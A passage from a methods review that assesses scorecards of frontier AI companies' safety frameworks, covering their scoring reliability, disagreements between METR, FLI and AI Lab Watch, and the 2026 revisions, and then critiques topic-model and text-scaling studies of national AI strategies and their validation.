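Stelling and colleagues report little substantial disagreement, but this is weak evidence of reliability because reviewers who have already seen a score and the argument for it are likely to move towards it. Dividing the scoring between researchers also makes one of the main findings hard to interpret. The gap between the median (20 per cent) and the peer ceiling (75 per cent) is 55 points for governance, compared with 22 to 33 points for the other dimensions. They attribute this to companies mostly not adopting governance practices they could borrow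 from banking, nuclear power and aviation. That may be right, but governance is also the only dimension that the second researcher scored, and a scorer who gives very high and very low scores more readily would produce the same pattern.

Having two people score the same criteria independently could separate these explanations. The team could calculate a weighted kappa, which treats 50 against 75 as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 75. It could also measure how much a company's total typically changes with the scorer, and whether the gap between Meta's 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's 20 is larger than that. Scoring a random fifth of the criteria twice would take 156 extra scores.

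For now, the closest substitute is to compare the scores that SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, gave the same framework at different times. OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025 and had not replaced it by December. SaferAI gave it 38 per cent for governance in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The score was 39 in the first version of the study and 35 in the current one. No company's governance score changed by more than four points between the two versions, but some individual marks changed much more. OpenAI's mark for using external auditors fell from 75 to 50, and Google DeepMind's mark for sharing information with other companies and governments rose from 10 to 50.

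Some of these changes may be corrections, and a team repeating its own work is a weak test. Still, the totals look steadier than the individual marks, presumably because errors partly cancel out. A researcher interested in a particular commitment should read the rationale and the framework rather than rely on the mark.

### Nine shared headings

A list of the frameworks' common features gives a very different impression. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, helped to popularise safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies and nine elements. All twelve have measures against misuse of released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven have security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Nine have capability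 thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. The rarest element, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, appears in seven.

Of the 108 possible combinations of company and element, 89 (82 per cent) are present. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements, so by this measure their frameworks are identical. In the first version of Stelling and colleagues' study, the same six score from 19 to 35 per cent.

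Two of METR's elements have a close counterpart among the 65 criteria. The table sets METR's entries beside the scores from that first version.

| Company | METR: conditions for halting development | Stelling and colleagues: policy on halting development | METR: timing and frequency of evaluations | Stelling and colleagues: evaluation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 50% | Yes | 100% |
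| OpenAI | Yes | 25% | Yes | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 10% | Yes | 10% |
| Meta | Yes | 75% | Yes | 0% |
| G42 | Yes | 25% | Yes | 50% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 25% | Yes | 75% |
| Magic | Yes | 25% | Yes | 50% |
| NVIDIA | Yes | 25% | No | 0% |
| Amazon | No | 25% | Yes | 0% |
| xAI | No | 50% | No | 0% |
| Naver | No | 10% | Yes | 90% |
| Cohere | No | 0% | No | 0% |

Some of the differences are to be expected, because METR records only whether a framework includes an element, while the rubric grades it. METR lists eight companies as having conditions for halting development, and their scores range from 10 to 75 per cent. But xAI, which METR does not list, scores higher than six of the eight. On evaluation frequency, three companies that METR lists score zero. METR's heading also covers when evaluations take place, so a promise to test before release may be enough for METR without earning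 a mark for frequency. This does not explain the xAI result, where the two teams seem to have read the same framework differently.

METR's excerpts also show how much the content varies under a shared heading. Most of the companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Google DeepMind's if it adds expected harm in reference scenarios compared with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so the model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model had the same ability. METR warns that each policy is unique and some differ substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds many similarities between frameworks, but also differences in risk tiers, thresholds, evaluation frequency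 and promised safeguards.

METR's list also doesn't show whether the frameworks are growing more alike. In August 2024 every framework it had studied used capability thresholds, and by December 2025 nine in twelve did. The three without them, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, were all new to the list. As with national strategies, the share fell because the group changed, and it would have fallen even if no company had dropped its thresholds.

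### Rankings that disagree

Two other scorecards cover the frameworks as part of wider assessments of AI companies. One is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, including safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every domain. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the experts agreed.

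In the frameworks domain, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Anthropic and OpenAI also rank first and second in Stelling and colleagues' study, but the two results are not independent, because the panel used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, although neither has published a framework. Panel members gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing safety commitments, so the grades measure more than the text of a framework.

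AI Lab Watch, the work of Zach Stein-Perlman alone, scores what companies do about safety as well as what they promise (Stein-Perlman, 2025). It gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, while Stelling and colleagues give them 20 and 21. Both scorecards could be right, because Meta can have an unusually explicit framework and still do little that Stein-Perlman counts as improving safety. Whether companies keep their commitments is a separate question, and scoring texts against a rubric doesn't show whether they do.

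In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman also writes that he does not "feel great about the numbers" and sees the site mostly as a collection of information. A convergence study needs more reliable scores because it uses them as data. Meta and Google DeepMind are identical on METR's list, a point apart on one scorecard and fifteen points apart on another. A researcher who switched from one measure to another between two dates could report convergence or divergence even if neither company's framework had changed.

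### Templates from governments and from METR

The frameworks share headings partly because companies follow the same pledges and rules. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Their pledge lists elements that a framework should include. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires a framework. It must contain measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

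METR (2025) released a template framework with example wording and placeholder sections that anyone may copy. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code and partly on its own list of common elements, so each company that uses the template will make the elements on that list more common.

These rules standardise headings more than content. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds but lets it choose them, so one company can comply with a low threshold and another with a high one. Such a law would produce roughly the combination of 82 per cent on METR's list and a median of 18 per cent against the rubric.

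Companies also influence legislators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies comparison of US state bills with the EU's AI Act and voluntary company frameworks, finds that the more ambitious bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, well before the Code or SB 53 existed. A shared heading in a 2026 framework could therefore reflect a legal requirement, or an industry practice that legislators later wrote into law. Researchers could try to tell these apart by checking whether the elements a law requires spread faster after its adoption than those it omits.

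### The revisions of 2026

Most of the published scores describe frameworks that companies have since replaced. METR's December 2025 list covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and has since reached version 3.4. Anthropic also published a separate framework for SB 53 shortly before that law took effect, so researchers now have to choose which document to score.

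In version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained this change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened several commitments in their 2025 revisions without a clear justification. Google DeepMind, for instance, had named three internal councils that would review its decisions, but replaced their names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

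The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some companies now make such pledges depend on what competitors do. Over the same period, these four companies and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

This may be real convergence, but towards weaker commitments. In the first version of Stelling and colleagues' study, the four companies scored 75, 50, 25 and 10 per cent on halting development, a standard deviation of about 25 points. In the extreme case, if the revisions had brought all four down to 10, the standard deviation would be zero, which is complete downward sigma-convergence. A list of headings might not show the change at all, because a framework with a conditional pause still contains conditions for halting development.

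### Too few documents for most automatic methods

Nobody appears to have published a computational comparison of the companies' frameworks. The nearest equivalent is *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute. It used five language models to compare the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, none of them a company framework. Each model rated similarity from 0 to 5 on fifteen subjects. The ratings often varied between models, and on average they differed by one to two points from those of three human experts. The method also assigns a 0 whenever either document omits a subject, so two documents that both omit it count as completely different on that subject.

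The small number of frameworks is a problem for unsupervised methods, which look for patterns without examples of right answers. A topic model, for instance, finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates each group's share of every document. It needs many documents to separate a subject from one author's way of writing about it. Company frameworks are full of house terms, such as Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Officer", OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". With twelve documents, a topic model could easily produce close to one topic per company, and the frameworks would look divergent even if their commitments were similar.

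Splitting the frameworks into paragraphs would give the model hundreds of texts but still only twelve companies to compare, because paragraphs from one framework share authors and vocabulary. By contrast, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies topic models to 91 policies and checks one of its main findings against 883 documents from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws and similar texts.

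Validating an automatic measure of strictness against Stelling and colleagues' totals would also be difficult, because they cover only twelve companies. If the measure had a correlation of 0.5 with the totals, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the measure could track the totals closely or not at all.

Methods that compare two texts at a time don't need a large corpus. A researcher could search the frameworks for passages copied from METR's template, or compare the nine versions of Anthropic's policy. This would show who borrowed wording and when. It would be less useful for judging commitments, because a measure of shared wording would hardly change if "would" became "may".

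## Topic models of national AI strategies

Twelve safety frameworks are too few for a topic model, but there are more national AI strategies, and since 2020 several teams have used topic models to compare them. Topic models are attractive because researchers don't have to write a codebook first. Instead, they interpret each group of words after the software has found it. The corpora are still small. The largest project on AI strategies has 213 documents, while methodologists have tested topic models on thousands of newspaper articles or more than a hundred thousand Facebook posts.

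### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

Most of these studies use latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003, or a model that builds on it. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart point out in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (2021) that LDA's inventors presented it as a tool for finding and classifying documents, and that social scientists later began using it to measure concepts.

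LDA starts from a deliberately unrealistic account of how people write. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. An imaginary author produces a document in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 100 per cent.
2. For each word position, pick a topic at random according to those shares.
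3. Pick a word at random from that topic's list of probabilities.

If $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in document $d$, and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, then the chance of finding $w$ at any position in the document is

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

Take an invented vocabulary of four words and two topics:

| | laboratory | grant | data | audit |
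|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research topic | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rules topic | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In a strategy that is 75 per cent research and 25 per cent rules, the chance that a word is "data" is $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Each topic contributes half of that figure, so an occurrence of "data" is equally likely to come from either. In a strategy with the opposite mixture, the chance that "data" comes from the rules topic is $0.225 / 0.25$, or 90 per cent. A topic model can therefore count the same word towards different topics depending on the other words in the document, which a plain word count can't do.

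The researcher has only the documents, so the software has to infer the topics and each document's share of them from the words. It starts from a guess, then adjusts the topics and the shares in turn until further changes barely improve how well they account for the observed words. A different starting guess can lead to different topics.

### Number of topics, preparation of the text and labels

The researcher must choose the number of topics before fitting the model, and this choice affects how similar the documents look. Suppose one strategy gives 40 per cent of its text to research funding, 10 to skills, 30 to ethics and 20 to law, and another gives them 10, 40, 20 and 30. The second would have to reassign 40 per cent of its text to match the first. If the researcher merges funding with skills and ethics with law, both strategies become half development and half rules, and the difference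 disappears. Merging topics can never increase the share of text that would have to be reassigned. Refitting the model with fewer topics usually loses detail in the same way, although the new topics won't simply be the old ones merged.

Fitting too many topics causes the opposite problem, where a topic mostly reflects how one document is written. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* fits ten topics to ten antitrust texts, and a single British law accounts for more than half of the total weight of the tenth topic.

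Software can score models with different numbers of topics, but the scores rarely determine which number to use. A study of 31 strategies published between 2017 and 2021 consulted four statistical criteria and then chose three topics, because larger models were harder to interpret. *From patterns to meaning* (Guenduez, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 3, 6, 9 and 15 topics for 31 AI policies from 27 countries, and also chose three. Three topics are reasonable for an overview but less suitable for judging convergence, because such broad topics can show few differences between governments.

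Researchers must also choose how to prepare the text. They usually drop punctuation, numbers and very common words, convert everything to lower case, and reduce words to a stem (so that "technology" and "technological" both become "technolog"). The study of 31 strategies also deleted "AI", "strategy", and the names of countries, languages and nationalities. Otherwise, the model could easily produce a topic for each country. Guenduez and colleagues extended their list of deleted words after looking at their first results. This is common practice, but it lets researchers keep adjusting until the topics look sensible.

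Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that decisions about how to prepare text have "profound effects" on the results of real models. They argue that theory is usually too vague to tell a researcher which words to keep. Seven yes-or-no decisions allow $2^7 = 128$ versions of the same corpus, and most papers report results for only one. In their example, a program that arranges British party manifestos from left to right by vocabulary can order them differently depending on how the researcher prepared the text. They released software that repeats the preparation in many ways and shows how much the results vary, and anyone with a corpus of AI strategies could run it.

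Finally, because the model only numbers the topics, the researcher names them, usually after reading their most probable words and some typical passages. In the three-topic model of Guenduez and colleagues, the third topic is labelled "developing human-centered AI". Its most distinctive word stems include "ethic" and "trustworthi", which fit, but also "feder", "commiss", "ministri" and "agenc", which have as much to do with how a government is organised. The word "human" is not among its top words, but it is in the list for the first topic, which they call exploiting the potentials of AI. The label may still be right, because they also read representative paragraphs, but a reader can't confirm it from the word lists.

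### Structural topic models and BERTopic

Like LDA, a structural topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, but it also includes information about the document, such as its country and year, so researchers can estimate how a topic's share varies with them. Guenduez and colleagues used both country and year, and split their documents into roughly 1,750 passages of 250 words.

Splitting the documents into passages doesn't add countries to the sample. With 31 documents from 27 countries, at least 23 countries have only one document each, so for most of them the data can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the year. The ethics topic could rise because governments changed their views or because different governments were publishing. Yearly counts of themes have the same problem. A trend line for the average share also shows only the direction of change, not whether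 the spread shrank.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) describes how BERTopic works. A pretrained language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with related meanings (384 numbers with BERTopic's default model). The software then shortens these lists, groups nearby texts into clusters, and picks out each cluster's characteristic words. BERTopic assigns each text to one cluster, whereas LDA gives it shares of several topics. To analyse a national strategy that covers schools, hospitals and data protection, a researcher therefore has to split it into passages first and count how many fall in each cluster.

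BERTopic takes context into account, so it can separate different uses of a word. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied it and LDA to the same Reddit posts about generative AI in education. BERTopic found a group of posts in which "LLM" meant a master's degree in law. LDA counts words without context and could not separate this meaning from large language models. But four of the 18 LDA topics, including one about losing jobs to AI, had no counterpart in BERTopic. Because two methods can produce such different topics from the same corpus, a difference between two studies of AI strategies may come from the method.

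### What the studies found

One of the first analyses, from 2020, covered policy documents from 25 countries. It combined a topic model with a count of eleven ethical principles and described differences between geographical and cultural groups of countries.

The study of 31 strategies assigned each government a main role. It coded the strategies by hand for thirteen functions of the state and grouped these into three themes: development (such as research and public-sector uses), control (such as ethics and regulation) and promotion (such as skills and support for companies). It gave the three LDA topics the same names. Control made up 39 per cent of the corpus, development 32 and promotion 28. The study concluded that EU countries mostly emphasise control, that China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and several formerly communist countries in Europe emphasise development, and that the UK, the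 US and Ireland emphasise promotion.

They also report that all three themes are present in every strategy. The LDA results aren't evidence for this, because the Dirichlet distribution gives every topic at least a small share of every document. The large differences in shares are more informative. Control makes up over 70 per cent of the strategies of Denmark, Germany and Sweden, while development makes up over 70 per cent in Japan, South Korea and Russia.

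The final classification averages the LDA shares with the results of the hand coding, which can hide a disagreement between the two. LDA classes more than 70 per cent of New Zealand's strategy as control, yet New Zealand ends up in the promotion group. Unless one of the published lists contains a mistake, the hand coding must have put promotion more than 40 percentage points ahead of control, while LDA put control more than 40 points ahead of promotion. The average is not much use when the methods disagree this strongly, and the disagreement is a reason to reread the strategy.

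Part of the conflict may arise because the hand coding counts a function however briefly a strategy mentions it, while LDA responds to the amount of text. The promotion theme also contains five of the thirteen functions, while the other themes contain four each, and one of those five, human capital, appears in all 31 strategies.

Guenduez and Mettler (2023), in *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, used a structural topic model and a qualitative reading to study the policies of 33 countries. They found six common narratives, whose prominence varied over time and between countries, and three roles that governments claim for themselves: enabler, leader and regulator.

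The project with 213 documents comes from George Mason University. In the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) covered the national plans of 54 countries and reports from ministries and other public bodies. They used ensemble LDA, which fits the model many times and keeps the topics that recur, so the results depend less on any one random starting point. They found a set of common elements, which they call an "AI wardrobe", that countries combine in different ways rather than following a single grand strategy. They also sorted countries into clusters. In a separate analysis that left out the national plans, researchers at the university found five topics across 38 countries, 30 of which had documents on data and governance.

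In a Gothenburg master's thesis, *A Comparative Study with LDA and BERTopic*, Söderwall and Telešova (2025) grouped AI policies from an OECD collection by type of government, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Ethics and digital governance appeared to some degree in all four groups. Otherwise, full democracies emphasised regulating existing technology, flawed democracies emphasised military development, hybrid regimes emphasised practical implementation, and authoritarian regimes emphasised research and state control. The index counts the United States as a flawed democracy, so the military result could reflect a large number of American defence documents rather than an emphasis shared across the group.

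More recent work mostly combines topic models with close reading. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) applies both methods to EU policies, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), by the same team, applies them to agreements and other instruments above the national level. The 2025 paper also describes an earlier study that used a structural topic model to compare Chinese, EU and US policies and found significant differences in their priorities.

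### Do the studies agree?

The two studies agree most about the EU. The study of 31 strategies places most EU members in the control group, and Singh and colleagues find that EU policies go deepest on data governance and ethics. This agreement is some evidence for the pattern because the studies use different models and somewhat different documents, though both corpora must contain many of the same strategies.

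The two studies agree less about the United States and China. Singh and colleagues describe both countries as strong on basic research, while the study of 31 strategies puts China under development and the US under promotion. Both descriptions could be accurate, since one concerns the depth of research policy and the other the balance of a whole strategy. But they give opposite impressions of whether the two countries have similar AI policies.

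Three studies each identify three roles for the state, but only one role seems to match across all of them. The study of 31 strategies lists development, control and promotion; another lists enabler, leader and regulator; and Guenduez and colleagues' 2025 paper lists exploiting AI's potential, building capacity and developing human-centred AI. Control, regulator and human-centred AI look like the same idea. The capacity-building topic has "research", "skill", "talent" and "startup" among its top words, so it covers much of both development and promotion. The topic on AI's potential contains many words about applications, such as "patient", "traffic", "robot" and "car", and has no obvious equivalent among the three roles in the study of 31 strategies.

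The numbers of topics are even less comparable. Guenduez and Mettler found six narratives in 2023, and a team that included both of them found three frames in 2025. This difference doesn't show that governments' stories about AI converged, because the later team also tried a six-topic model and preferred the simpler one.

### Why a shared label is not enough

Each model estimates its own word probabilities for each topic, so a topic called "governance" in one model need not match a topic with the same name in another. Suppose the first gives "data" a probability of 0.4, "sharing" 0.3, "access" 0.2 and "standard" 0.1, and the second gives "risk" 0.4, "audit" 0.3, "data" 0.2 and "standard" 0.1. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word gives an overlap of 0.3 out of 1. A government could devote half its strategy to the first topic and very little to the second.

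*Decoding Funded Research* (2025) matches topics from LDA, a structural topic model and BERTopic by calculating their similarity and setting a threshold. This is better than relying on labels, but a high score still needs checking. One pair scored 0.852 and received the joint label "Mechanical Engineering & Sports Technology". The topics share general words such as "design", "system" and "vehicle", but one topic's distinctive words are "bike", "sport" and "suspension", while the other's are "vibration", "weight" and "force".

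This problem affects the Gothenburg thesis because Söderwall and Telešova fitted and tuned a separate model for each of the four types of government. A subject that forms its own topic in one model may be part of a broader topic in another, so the absence of a military topic doesn't show that a group of governments ignored the military. They partly address this by comparing all topics with the same eleven categories, which are based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

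Fitting one model to all the documents is usually better, because every document then has shares of the same topics. It also allows comparison over time, although new vocabulary, such as that of generative AI, may form its own topic and exaggerate the difference between early and recent strategies.

Even a perfectly matched topic shows only that documents discuss the same subject, and they may take different positions on it. Most lists of common words include "not", "must" and "may", so deleting those words can erase the difference between promising binding rules and rejecting them, or between a requirement and an option. A government that spends ten pages explaining why it rejects new AI laws could easily have more of its strategy assigned to a regulation topic than one that announces a law in a paragraph.

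For this reason, moving from topics to government roles requires a large inference in the study of 31 strategies. The study describes governments in the control group as putting protection from risk ahead of innovation. The topic shares show only that these governments used a lot of the control topic's vocabulary. To find out whether they would restrict a profitable but risky product, a reader has to examine the provisions themselves.

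### Testing topics on human readers

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised a simple test of whether topics make sense to people. They took the five most probable words in a topic, added an intruder word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked online workers to find the word that didn't belong. Nearly everyone can find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If a topic has no clear theme, people have to guess, and are right about one time in six.

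In a second test, workers read the title and opening of a document and saw four topics, three of them prominent in the document according to the model. They had to pick out the fourth. Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, fitted to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles.

Models that predicted unseen text better often produced topics that people found harder to interpret. The correlated topic model, a relative of LDA, generally predicted best and did worst with human readers. One weak topic from the newspaper articles included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Similarly, in Söderwall and Telešova's thesis, LDA did better on the automatic measures, but BERTopic's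 topics were easier to interpret.

In the second test, people and models agreed well on narrow articles, such as one about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. National AI strategies also cover many subjects, so people and models may agree poorly on them too.

Coherent words don't guarantee a correct label, so Ying and colleagues added tests for labels. They fitted models to 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators and took twenty topics from the 100-topic model. Members of the team wrote one set of labels after reading the top words and 50 posts per topic. Research assistants wrote another set from the top words alone. One topic was labeled "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" in the first set and "Planned Parenthood" in the second.

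Workers then saw a post on domestic policy with four labels, and had to pick either the label that fitted best or the one that did not belong. Random guesses would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers when all four labels concerned domestic policy.

| Task | Labels from careful reading | Labels from word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Find the label that does not belong | 70.3% | 49.0% |
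| Find the best label | 78.8% | 71.7% |

When the wrong options came from military or foreign policy, workers chose the best careful label 96.4 per cent of the time. Labels are therefore fairly safe for broad distinctions but need more care for fine ones. "Development" and "promotion" in AI policy are closely related, as two domestic topics are, and a strategy's section on research grants for companies could reasonably carry either label.

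A typical batch of 500 tasks for these tests cost Ying and colleagues only $25 to $60. They warn, however, that scores from different corpora are hard to compare, because technical documents make the task harder, and that the tests should not replace checks designed for a particular study. Among 20 articles with topic models in three leading political science journals from 2018 to early 2021, only five reported such a check. Nineteen gave lists of words, and more than half offered no other evidence of what the topics meant.

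A review of 789 topic-model studies published between 2004 and 2022 found no standard practice either. It counted 445 differently described validation methods and reduced them to 32 common ones in eight groups. The most frequent was comparing several models (61 per cent of studies), followed by judging the topics from the model's own output (54 per cent). Only 22 per cent compared the topics qualitatively with outside information such as events or theory. The combinations of methods became no more uniform over time. These figures probably overstate how common validation is in the field, because the review included only studies that mentioned validity or validation in connection with their topic model.

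The reviewers see some justification for the variety of tests. They argue that topic models are exploratory and that no single test can suit every use, because a model that is good for summarising documents may be bad for tracking themes over time. This is a fair defence, but without a standard test, each researcher has more responsibility to explain why the chosen test suits the claim.

### The checks behind the AI strategy studies

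| Study | Model | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of 25 countries (2020) | Topic model with clustering | A reverse search from topics |
| Study of 31 strategies | LDA, three topics | Four criteria for the number of topics; word lists; comparison with hand coding |
| Guenduez and Mettler | Structural topic model, six narratives | Qualitative narrative analysis |
| Singh and colleagues | Ensemble LDA | Stability over repeated fits; topic coherence; word lists |
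| Söderwall and Telešova | LDA and BERTopic, fitted by type of government | Coherence and diversity scores; qualitative reading; coherence with and without tagging words by part of speech |
| Guenduez and colleagues | Structural topic model, three topics | Coherence for different numbers of topics; word lists; two coders reading passages; review by three others |

The list contains no intruder test and no label test with outside readers. The Gothenburg comparison of coherence scores with and without part-of-speech tagging comes closest to Denny and Spirling's test, and it varies one decision about preparing the text. Ensemble LDA shows that a topic reappears across repeated fits of the model, but a topic that reappears every time can still have the wrong label.

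Guenduez and colleagues did the most thorough human check. Two coders independently studied the top words and ten representative paragraphs for each topic, then met to settle disagreements. Three other researchers reviewed the result, but they saw finished labels and descriptions, just as the reviewers of the safety-framework scores saw existing scores. Asking them to choose which of the three labels fitted each unlabelled passage would have been a stronger test.

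That test would also work for the study of 31 strategies, where guessing would succeed one time in three. The intruder test for documents would not, because it needs three prominent topics and a fourth as the intruder, and both studies have only three topics. The comparison of LDA with hand coding is potentially the most valuable check in the table, since the two methods can contradict each other. To serve as a test, though, it needed to include how often the methods agreed before their results were averaged. The case of New Zealand suggests that this figure would have been informative.

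None of these findings measures sigma-convergence. To measure it, a researcher could fit a single model to an early and a late strategy from each of the same countries and compare the standard deviation of each topic's share across countries at the two dates. This comparison assumes that topic shares form a proper scale, on which a step from 10 to 20 per cent means the same as a step from 60 to 70. Ying and colleagues note that their tests with human readers do not establish this. If the assumption is wrong, a smaller standard deviation could be a property of the scale. The researcher would at least have to check whether the spread still fell with different numbers of topics and different ways of preparing the text.

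## Placing documents on scales and sorting countries into groups

Topic shares may not form a proper scale, but political scientists have methods designed to produce one. These scaling methods estimate a document's position on a line, for example from permissive to strict AI rules. A researcher who had positions for the same countries at two dates could compare the standard deviations and test for sigma-convergence directly. The two best-known methods, Wordscores and Wordfish, come from research on party manifestos, where political scientists have tested them repeatedly.

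### Wordscores

Wordscores starts from documents whose positions the researcher already knows. Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, call these reference texts and take their positions from sources such as expert surveys. The software scores each word according to which reference texts use it most. It then gives every new document the average score of its words:

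$$P_{wr} = \frac{F_{wr}}{\sum_r F_{wr}} \qquad S_w = \sum_r P_{wr} A_r \qquad S_v = \sum_w F_{wv} S_w$$

Here $F_{wr}$ is word $w$'s share of reference text $r$, and $P_{wr}$ is the chance that an occurrence of the word comes from that text. $A_r$ is the text's known position, $S_w$ is the word's score, $F_{wv}$ is the word's share of the new document, and $S_v$ is that document's score. In Laver and colleagues' example, "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in text A and 30 times in text B. An occurrence of the word therefore has a 25 per cent chance of coming from A and a 75 per cent chance of coming from B. If A's position is −1 and B's is +1, the word's score is +0.5.

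An invented AI example shows a weakness. A permissive strategy has position 0, a strict law has position 10, and both contain only three words:

| Word | Share of the strategy | Share of the law | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| innovation | 15% | 5% | 2.5 |
| penalty | 5% | 15% | 7.5 |
| data | 80% | 80% | 5 |

A new document with the same mix of words as the law scores $0.05 \times 2.5 + 0.15 \times 7.5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.25$, not 10. One with the strategy's mix scores 4.75, not 0. Words that both reference texts use equally often pull every document's score towards the middle.

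Laver and colleagues correct for this by stretching the new scores until their standard deviation equals that of the reference texts. This removes the differences in spread that a convergence study needs to measure. If a researcher stretched the scores of the 2019 and 2025 strategies separately, both years would have the same standard deviation, even if governments' positions had moved closer together or further apart.

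Using the raw scores, or stretching both years together, avoids that problem, but the spread of scores can still shrink just because shared vocabulary takes up more of each document. Suppose "data" grew from 80 to 90 per cent of every document and the shares of the other two words halved. The scores of 4.75 and 5.25 would become 4.875 and 5.125, halving the spread, although the balance between innovation and penalties had not changed.

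The method also gives each score a standard error, which shrinks as a document gets longer. The standard error reflects only the variation in the document's word scores, so a badly chosen reference text can put a long document in the wrong place with a very small standard error.

### Wordfish

Wordfish doesn't need reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, introduced it with an analysis of German parties from 1990 to 2005. The model treats the number of times word $j$ appears in document $i$ as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The average of that distribution, $\lambda_{ij}$, depends on the document and the word:

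$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j \theta_i$$

The term $\alpha_i$ adjusts for the document's length and $\psi_j$ for how common the word is. The document's position is $\theta_i$, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the word's frequency depends on that position. If "penalty" has a $\beta$ of 0.5, a document at +1 should use it about 2.7 times as often ($e^{0.5 \times 2}$) as an otherwise similar document at −1.

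The researcher has only the word counts, so the software estimates the document values and word values in turns, as Riesch (2025) explains in *Wordkrill*. It holds the word values fixed while it fits the document values, and rescales the document positions to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then it holds the document values fixed while it fits the word values, and repeats the cycle until the estimates settle.

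The rescaling causes the same problem as stretching does in Wordscores. If 2019 and 2025 were fitted separately, the estimated positions would have a standard deviation of 1 in both years. Fitting all the documents together solves this, but only if words keep their meaning and the documents differ mainly along one dimension. With AI strategies, the biggest difference could easily be that only the recent ones discuss generative AI. The positions would then mostly reflect publication dates.

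### How the methods did on party manifestos

*Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2015) applied both methods to 254 Danish and German manifestos from 33 elections. It compared the estimated left-right order of the parties with expert rankings, the average position of each party's voters, and the Manifesto Project's hand coding. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

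| | Experts | Voters | Hand coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordscores, Denmark | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wordscores, Germany | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wordfish, Denmark | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wordfish, Germany | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

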